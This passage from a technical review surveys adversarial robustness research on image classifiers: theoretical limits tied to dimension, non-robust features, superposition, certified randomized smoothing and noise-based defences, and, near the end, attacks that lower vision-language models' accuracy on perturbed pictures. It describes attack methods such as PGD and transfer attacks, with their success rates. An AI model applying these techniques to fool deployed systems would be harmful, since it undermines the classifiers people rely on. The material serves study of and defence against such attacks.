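The proof covers statistical query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. Gradient descent is one, because each step uses an average gradient. The number of queries any such algorithm needs grows exponentially with d, even if every answer is extremely precise. The proof doesn't cover methods such as nearest-neighbour classification, though Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn believe these fail too.

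The problem is artificial, and nobody has shown that robust features in photographs are hidden in this way. The steady rise in robust accuracy since 2017 is evidence against a strict computational barrier at today's levels of accuracy, though one could still exist at higher levels.

### Where the boundary goes, and when overfitting is harmless

Two papers from 2026 give more favourable results for adversarial training, under strict conditions. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the ideal adversarially trained classifier with the Bayes classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on clean inputs. They allow both classifiers to have boundaries of any shape and assume unlimited data.

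The two boundaries are provably at most a constant times ε apart if the Bayes boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. A previous bound was of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which barely shrinks with ε when d is in the thousands. The new rate doesn't depend on d, but the constant does, and in the smooth case it grows in proportion to d. This suggests that adversarial training doesn't inherently have to distort the boundary much. If a real network loses a lot of clean accuracy, the cause may be limited data or a limited network.

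Their guarantee for finite data requires at least about ε^(−Cd) examples, where C lies between 1.5 and 3. For ε = 8/255, this is more than 10⁴⁵ examples in just 20 dimensions, so the guarantee can't explain why adversarial training works as well as it does with 50,000 images.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, study when a network can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still resist attacks on new data. Their inputs consist of a few patches. One contains the class signal, a vector μ, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. For a simplified vision transformer and an ℓ2 attack of size τ on each patch, the error rate under attack is at most

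e^(−C(‖μ‖/σ)²(1 − τ/‖μ‖)²)

for some constant C, provided that τ is small enough compared with the signal. Overfitting is harmless here because the signal is the same in every example of a class, while the noise differs each time and is nearly perpendicular to everything else in high dimensions. The network can memorise the noise in one example without disturbing its answers on others.

The theorem requires a patch dimension of at least order N⁴, where N is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, that is about 6 × 10¹⁸. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a small version of ImageNet reportedly agree with the theory, but its guarantee doesn't cover data sets of that size. Wu and colleagues' full-sized transformer did overfit when trained only on the original CIFAR-10 images.

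In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove that overfitted networks can have good robustness on new data when the classes are well separated and the perturbations are small enough, but they construct these networks directly instead of training them. They also conclude that some gap between training and test robustness is inevitable.

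### Which limits bind in practice

On the original 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the shortage of data matters most. Rice and colleagues doubled the width of their WideResNet, which roughly quadruples the number of parameters, and its best accuracy under attack rose from 56.8% to 58.2%. The extra unlabelled photographs raised a smaller network's accuracy by 6.5 points. Larger networks also overfitted: at every width tried, the network was less robust on test images at the end of training than at its best point.

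Once synthetic images remove the shortage of training data, most further gains in robustness come from larger networks and longer training. In Bartoldson and colleagues' scaling experiments, with rare exceptions, a network was trained on each image only once, so it could memorise little of its training set. Its failures under attack must come mainly from other causes, such as its size, the length of training, differences between synthetic and real images, or attacks that change what the image shows.

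## Is the cause high dimension, or the features that networks learn?

Many adversarial examples exploit real patterns in photographs that help predict the class but that a small change can reverse. On this account, a network fails under attack more because of the patterns it has learned than because of the number of input dimensions. The two explanations overlap, because a pattern can be fragile as a result of being the sum of thousands of faint clues.

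### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

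E[ min over permitted δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second. Ordinary training rewards both kinds equally.

To find out whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends each class to another.
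3. Add a small perturbation that makes the network give the image its target label. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 budget was 0.5.
4. Replace the image's correct label with the target label. A person now sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone.
6. Test it on clean images with their correct labels.

| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Nine-class ImageNet |
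|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Targets set by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The last row is the most striking because the fixed rule always pairs the visible object with the wrong label, so a network that had learned to recognise the objects would get nearly every clean image wrong. The new network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in clean photographs and predict their class.

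The random-target result is weaker evidence. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on the same images using only ten robust features. It reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images with random targets, but 6.81% with the fixed rule. The perturbations had therefore slightly strengthened some robust features too, and only the fixed rule prevents a network from benefiting. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the ImageNet figure.)

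Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse. They altered random images until an adversarially trained network's last layer of features responded as it did to a given training image, then gave them that image's label. A network trained on these images without adversarial training was accurate on the original test set and fairly robust. When they built the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the network trained on them had almost no robustness.

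Networks can perform well using features that people can't see. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, rewarded a face-recognition network for relying on non-robust features. An attacker could then recognisably reconstruct only 6.5% of faces from the network, down from 84%, but the network became easier to fool.

### Adversarial examples without useful features

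Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one network but contain nothing useful for another to learn. Each step of his attack moves a CIFAR-10 image towards the target class for the network under attack, and towards the image's true class for ten other networks. This cancels patterns that all the networks share. The table gives his results at the standard perturbation budget of 8/255, where the target is the class after the true one in the list.

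| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Trained on the relabelled images: accuracy on clean images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| The same network, scored against the shifted labels | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Because the perturbations contained no useful pattern, the new network learned to associate the visible objects with their wrong labels. Fragile features therefore can't explain every adversarial example.

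Nakkiran also describes a task with no fragile features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 (black) to +1 (white), a linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel value. A ResNet18 trained on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified almost every test image after a change of 0.01. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the weakness came from overfitting.

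In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can also come from overfitting, concentration of measure or high dimension. They claim that fixing those causes would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images. This supports their explanation that adversarial examples transfer because networks trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. In their own tests, the architectures that learned most from a ResNet-50's relabelled adversarial images were also those its adversarial examples fooled most often.

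Nakkiran's objection to the definition of non-robust features is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that agrees with it on all natural images and differs only on other inputs. Every data set therefore has non-robust features under the formal definition. The relabelling experiment is better evidence than the definition, because a pattern that appears only outside natural images could not help a network classify clean test images.

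### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, prove that there can be a trade-off between a classifier's accuracy and its robustness. In their artificial problem, as in Tramèr and Boneh's, each input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The weak features are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +η or −η, with the same sign as the label.

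A single weak number is almost useless for predicting the class, but with η = 3/√d, a classifier that uses only the average of the weak numbers is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak number by 2η towards the other class makes this classifier wrong 99.9% of the time.

A more sophisticated classifier would not avoid the problem. An attacked example of class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and weak features that point to −1. Clean examples of class −1 look the same in the 5% of cases where their strong feature is misleading. To be 99% accurate, a classifier must answer −1 on at least four fifths of these clean examples, so it also tends to answer −1 on the attacked examples, where that answer is wrong. A classifier with an error rate of δ on clean inputs has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. This limit is 19% at 99% clean accuracy and 76% at 96%. A classifier that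 uses only the strong feature has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy of 95%.

Dimension affects how large the attack must be. If accuracy stays fixed, the required change, 2η, again shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. It is 0.6 for 100 weak features, 0.11 for 3,072 and 0.015 for 150,528. With 36 or fewer, the attack would need a budget of at least 1, which is enough to erase the strong feature as well.

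The result also depends on the norm. Under an ℓ2 budget, the weak features are more robust than the strong one, because cancelling them takes a typical distance of η√d = 3 in any dimension, while cancelling the strong one takes only 1.

Stutz and colleagues object that these attacked inputs are not proper adversarial examples, because the attack changes which class they most probably belong to. That is true of the artificial data, where the weak numbers help determine the correct answer. But people decide the correct answer for photographs, and they don't see the change. Yang and colleagues add that real image classes are far enough apart that the trade-off isn't intrinsic. Tsipras and colleagues allow for this, noting that a network may owe part of its accuracy to fragile features, and would lose that part in adversarial training, even where a perfect robust classifier exists.

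Their experiments suggest that lack of data is not the only reason for the loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images and reduced it when there were many. Raghunathan and colleagues found the opposite trend on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew.

### Fragility with only two input numbers

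Ilyas and colleagues analyse a case in which fragile features don't depend on high dimension. Each class has a Gaussian distribution, and the best classifier weights each direction by its signal divided by its variance. A weak signal can therefore get a large weight if the variance along that direction is even smaller.

Suppose a linear classifier separates two classes using two numbers. The first number averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.02 and −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best weights are 1 and 200, which give 98.7% accuracy, but changing the second number by 0.025 is enough to fool the classifier on a typical input. Ignoring the second number raises the required change to 1 but lowers accuracy to 84%. In Ilyas and colleagues' analysis, adversarial training acts as if the data varied more in every direction,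 which reduces the weight on directions in which the data vary little, such as the second number.

The relabelling experiment doesn't show which kind of fragile feature photographs contain. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries resemble the two-number case, and Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account resembles the case with many weak clues.

### Superposition

A third kind of explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer can represent a concept, such as "has fur", as a direction in the space of its neurons' outputs. Only as many directions can be mutually perpendicular as there are neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ (of length 1), the layer's reading of feature j is

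aⱼ + the sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vᵢ·vⱼ).

The second part, interference, is usually small because few features are active in any one image. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing their signs so that they all push the reading in the same direction. With 100 features in 20 neurons, a perturbation of the features with a given ℓ2 norm can typically move one reading at least √(100/20), or about 2.2, times as far as it could without overlap.

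*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that vulnerability in small networks rose with the number of features per neuron, but left open how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be the primary cause. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that vulnerability rose more than threefold as a result. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per neuron. The ordinary network Gorton and Lewis examined had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

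Gorton and Lewis then turned to ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, whose true features are unknown. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The approximation was more accurate for robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last stage of the network, PGD raised the number of active features from 126 to 351. Both measures are indirect, and Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

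Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a less consistent effect. They also used sparse autoencoders, but estimated the number of features a layer uses from how evenly its activity is spread across features. Adversarial training reduced this number on complex tasks or in small networks, and increased it on simple tasks in networks with spare capacity. If superposition were the main cause of fragility, robustness should not improve while superposition increases.

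Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to link superposition with non-robust features. The experiment capped 70 of 100 features at a size of 0.2 and the other 30 at 6, and adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak ones. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because the attack could change each input by a tenth of the average input's length, or roughly 1, which was enough to overwhelm any weak feature.

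### Interference in image classifiers

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition directly. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for k classes, the class with the most evidence is correct, and the network must pass everything through m neurons. With m = k, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the answer also altered the true class. With two neurons, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. (More classes also give the attacker more wrong answers to aim at.)

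Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the classes' evidence was uncorrelated, and 98% of the time when strong correlations forced the networks to arrange their features alike. PGD's perturbations also closely matched a formula based on the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This match is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems, because the formula is the gradient of the gap between two class scores, which PGD would follow in a linear network even without overlap. According to the 2026 review, too, the formula is not enough to establish superposition as the source.

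In an experiment on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer of neurons just before a vision transformer's output. For each attack, they measured how much it pushed the image towards the classes not involved in the error, and how much those classes' directions overlapped with the attack's direction. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.89 when the layer had two neurons and 0.16 when it had ten, one per class. Overlap therefore shapes the perturbation when the layer is narrow.

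Going from two neurons to ten had little effect on whether the attack succeeded. At a budget of 2/255, accuracy under attack was 11.5% with two neurons and 13.8% with ten, while clean accuracy rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. The attack overturned about 80% of correct answers with two neurons and 85% with ten. Stevinson and colleagues cite the flat robust accuracy as evidence that the fragility isn't just due to a lack of capacity. But the network was still not robust when every class had its own dimension. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, and they claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary.

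### Telling the accounts apart

Geometry alone and fragile features predict different results in several experiments:

| Experiment | Geometry alone | Fragile features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train on relabelled PGD images | Learns nothing useful | Classifies clean images | 43.7% on CIFAR-10 |
| Train normally on images built from a robust network's features | Still fragile | More robust | More robust |
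| Enlarge digits without adding detail | Smaller change per pixel needed | Same change per pixel | Same for a linear classifier, smaller for ordinary deep networks |

The second experiment is the clearest evidence that high dimension alone does not make networks vulnerable, because the images still had 3,072 values and the training method was unchanged. In the third, adversarial training removed the extra weakness on larger digits, so the weakness came from what the networks had learned.

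The feature account still needs geometry to explain why random noise is so harmless. In the two-number example, noise a few times as long as the attack would often cross the boundary too, but in high dimension it rarely does. The half-space rule of Ford and colleagues applies to any flat boundary, whatever features produce it.

Another test could compare the feature account with that of Salvatore and colleagues, who hold that a network can't become robust until the regions it assigns to each class have far fewer dimensions. The test would measure those regions in an ordinary network trained on the images built from robust features. If the network were robust but its regions still filled nearly all 3,072 dimensions, their account would be wrong.

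The most direct test for adversarially trained networks is to take the images that still fool the best of them, relabel each as its target class, and train a new network on them. Success would be harder to interpret than in the 2019 experiment, because some attacks on robust networks visibly change the object, and the new network could learn from those changes. Researchers would first have to remove the images that people also label as the target class.

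## Do other defences escape the effect of dimension?

Randomized smoothing partly escapes the effect of dimension. It comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain ℓ2 length can change the classifier's answer, and that length doesn't depend on the input dimension d. But if the attacker may change every colour value, the change per value that the proof covers shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and three papers from 2020 show that using a different kind of noise doesn't fix this. Some defences without a proof had higher reported accuracy, but it fell under better attacks. More training data and more computation at test time seem to help little unless the network has also had adversarial training.

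### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to give any classifier an ℓ2 guarantee. Their method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary network (the base classifier) on each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the base classifier gives that answer with probability p, where p is above one half, no perturbation shorter than

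R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote.

The proof derives its bound from the base classifier whose vote is easiest to overturn. For a perturbation of length r, this classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. The winning class's share of the vote falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and with any other base classifier with the same p, it keeps at least that much. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is 1.16, and the winning class keeps at least 63% of the vote after a perturbation of length 1.

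The formula is the half-space rule of Ford and colleagues, but here it gives the smallest possible distance to an error for the vote, rather than the largest possible distance for an ordinary network.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can't certify a radius above about 3.8σ.

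The table gives their results on 500 ImageNet pictures. The second column shows the most that every value can change at once while staying within the radius, assuming 224×224 pictures.

| ℓ2 radius | Change to every value | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 44% | 12% |

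The radii in the first two rows are too small to cover a one-level change to every pixel value. Covering the standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require a radius of 6.1.

On CIFAR-10, the standard budget of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74, which takes noise with σ of at least 0.46 even when the vote is unanimous. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) reports results for the much smaller budget of 2/255, which needs a radius of only 0.43. Smoothing certified 62.6% of test images, with a clean accuracy of 78.8%, while the methods without smoothing in the comparison certified at most 54.0%. One of Hou and Liu's adversarially trained networks kept 77.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at this budget, but with no guarantee against other attacks.

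### Why different noise doesn't help

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) prove in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that if the noise in each input value is independent, no other distribution can be much better than Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ attacks, even though Gaussian noise is suited to the ℓ2 norm.

A certificate based only on the vote must hold for every base classifier that could have produced that vote. One such classifier adds up all d input values and compares the total with a threshold. As with any linear classifier, chosen changes add up faster than random ones. Raising every value by ε raises the total by εd, while the noise in the total has a standard deviation of σ√d. An ε of order σ/√d is therefore enough to overturn the vote, whatever the distribution of the noise in each value.

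If the two leading classes have vote shares p₁ and p₂, the certified ℓ∞ radius is at most

σ/(2√(2d)) × (1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂).

With shares of 99% and 1%, this comes to 7.1σ/√d, compared with the 2.3σ/√d that Gaussian noise already provides. Changing the noise could therefore improve the guarantee by a factor of about three at most. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the base classifier's accuracy depended on the variance of the noise and almost not at all on its shape.

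The other two results cover more kinds of noise. Blum and colleagues allow the noise in different values to be correlated. They show that to give a fixed ℓ∞ guarantee for every base classifier, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the values, which eventually hides the picture. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) also lets the noise vary from one input to another, which Kumar and colleagues had suggested trying. The certified ℓ∞ radius still shrinks like 1/√d, as long as well-separated inputs remain distinguishable under the noise.

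The ℓ2 guarantee does not shrink as the dimension d grows, although *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) describes it as shrinking. The paper cites an upper limit of 5/√d times a typical length of the noise. But Gaussian noise with a fixed σ has a length of about σ√d, so the limit is about 5σ in any dimension.

### Ways round the barrier

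All three theorems limit what can be proved from the vote alone. They don't show that a particular smoothed network is fragile, since its base classifier may be nothing like the one that adds up every value. Certificates that use more information about the network could therefore be stronger. Yang, Duan and colleagues mention one such method, which was 100 times slower than theirs. They also leave open whether a scheme designed for many classes could do better than one that compares the top two.

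Another possibility is to add more noise to larger pictures, which may stay recognisable at a higher σ because averaging blocks of pixels cancels much of the noise. If σ can grow in proportion to √d without hurting accuracy, the ℓ∞ guarantee stays constant. Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32×32 to 48×48 and 64×64 and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same.

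However, enlarging a picture adds no detail, and people usually collect high-resolution photographs for tasks that need it. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet at the same noise level and found that the median certified ℓ2 radius was not substantially larger on ImageNet, so the guarantee per value was nearly seven times smaller there.

A third approach is to reduce the dimension before adding noise. *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) discards directions in which the data vary little, so an attacker gains nothing by using them. This enlarges the certified region, but it does not necessarily improve the worst case for an ℓ∞ attack. For example, brightening a whole picture moves it mostly in directions that the projection would keep, because overall brightness varies a lot between photographs.

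### Noise followed by a filter

Noise can also be used in a defence that offers no certificate. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to an image and then repeatedly apply a bilateral filter, which removes noise but keeps edges sharp by averaging each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour.

They argue that the two steps, filtering and adding noise, stop different attacks. An ideal filter moves an altered image back towards natural images, so it fails only if errors lie very close to the original. Noise moves the altered image in a random direction, which helps if the errors form thin filaments that a random move is likely to leave, but not if they fill a large region.

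They first tested a small CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The last column gives results for an attack that averages its gradient over many draws of the noise.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Standard ℓ∞ attack | Averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Filter | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
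| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |

The combination gained more than the sum of the two separate gains, as the argument predicts. But about half of its apparent robustness disappeared once the attack accounted for the noise.

With adversarial training, Stalder and colleagues' best network scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, above the 73.71% of Bartoldson and colleagues' record network. It scored 73.00% under the averaging version of AutoAttack, slightly below that record. Its clean accuracy, 90.12%, was also lower than the record network's, so the averaging attack overturned 19% of its correct answers, compared with 21% for the record network under standard AutoAttack. The reduction in training computation is a more convincing benefit. Stalder and colleagues used about 35% as much as the record network, and beat a network of the same size without the filter, which scored 71.41% and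 had used three times as many synthetic images.

Some of their other comparisons overstate the defence's benefit. Without the defence, their own WideResNet-28-10 scored 61.60%, whereas Wang and colleagues had reached 63.35% with the same amount of synthetic data and number of epochs. Adding noise and filtering raised the score to 67.2% under the averaging attack, which is 5.6 points above their own baseline but 3.9 above Wang and colleagues' result.

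Stalder and colleagues tried an attack adapted to the defence, which computes the perturbation on filtered images without the noise. The defence still helped at the usual budget, but its especially large advantage at bigger budgets disappeared. They suspect the filter partly hides the gradient.

### Oscillators and predictive learning

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without training on any attacked images. That would exceed the best adversarially trained network's 74.97%.

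Their network consists of coupled oscillators. Each oscillator is an arrow of fixed length that rotates over several steps. The coupling turns neighbouring arrows towards the same direction, which might damp a disturbance that affects only some of them. Before training on labels, the network learns to predict its internal description of one altered version of a picture from its description of another. Under attack, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 0.31% without this predictive training and 0.17% with it. The oscillator network scored 64.98% without it and 76.63% with it.

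The oscillators start from random positions, so the main test was AutoAttack's version for randomised networks, which averages over 20 draws. That attack allows for the randomness but isn't designed for oscillators, and it was not the strongest available. PGD with 100 steps lowered accuracy to 76.10%, and images computed to fool an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered it to 70.59%. An attack with no access to the network's internals therefore worked better than one with full access, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs of a hidden gradient. The true robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adapted attacks may reduce it further.

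Changing each arrow from two dimensions to four raised clean accuracy from 86.81% to 92.06%, but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. The input dimension was 3,072 in both cases. If the two-dimensional version is really robust, a network's design can matter far more than the size of its input. But the collapse would also make sense if the two-dimensional version mainly made gradients harder to follow. One way to check would be to compute attacks on the four-dimensional version and try them on the two-dimensional one.

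### More data without adversarial training

Extra data greatly improves adversarial training, but it seems to help much less by itself. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in the attack success rate, but larger data sets are usually used with larger models. In a formula that separates the two effects, ten times as much data accounts for a fall of only 0.46 points, while a model ten times as large accounts for a fall of 12.5 points.

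None of these attacks used gradients. They included coloured masks, shifts in hue, blur and changes of artistic style, many of them plainly visible. The results therefore apply to unusual pictures, and even the effect of model size may not carry over to small worst-case changes.

*Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence from large models that answer questions about pictures. The paper tests them on 200 pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool different models. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B classified 57.0% of the clean pictures correctly but only 13.0% of the altered ones, and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B fell from 63.5% to 27.0%. An attack computed directly on these models would probably reduce their accuracy further.

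### More computation at test time

A model that reasons about a picture before answering might notice that something is wrong. In an experiment by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) on the same 200 pictures, the longest reasoning lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. McDonald and colleagues suspected that reasoning helps only when the model can still make sense of the attacked picture. The table shows accuracy without and with written reasoning.

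| Model | Adversarial training | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Light | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | None | 63.5% → 68.5% | 27.0% → 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | None | 57.0% → 67.5% | 13.0% → 18.0% |

(The first three models chose from 30 labels and the last two from 1,000.)

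Only the two adversarially trained models improved by a statistically significant amount on attacked pictures, which fits the hypothesis. But they improved about as much on clean pictures, so reasoning made them better classifiers without narrowing the gap between clean and attacked pictures. For the other three models, the gap widened by 4 to 6 points.

McDonald and colleagues also attacked the LLaVA models directly with PGD, at the very large budget of 64/255. As a crude way to increase computation, they repeated part of the prompt that contradicted the attacker's goal. With five repetitions, the average number of steps needed to fool the extensively trained model rose from 25 to 63. For the model without adversarial training, it rose from 6.2 to 7.4. At 16/255, it rose from 19 to 27 for the lightly trained model. These increases add little work for an attacker, since each extra step is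 one more gradient computation.
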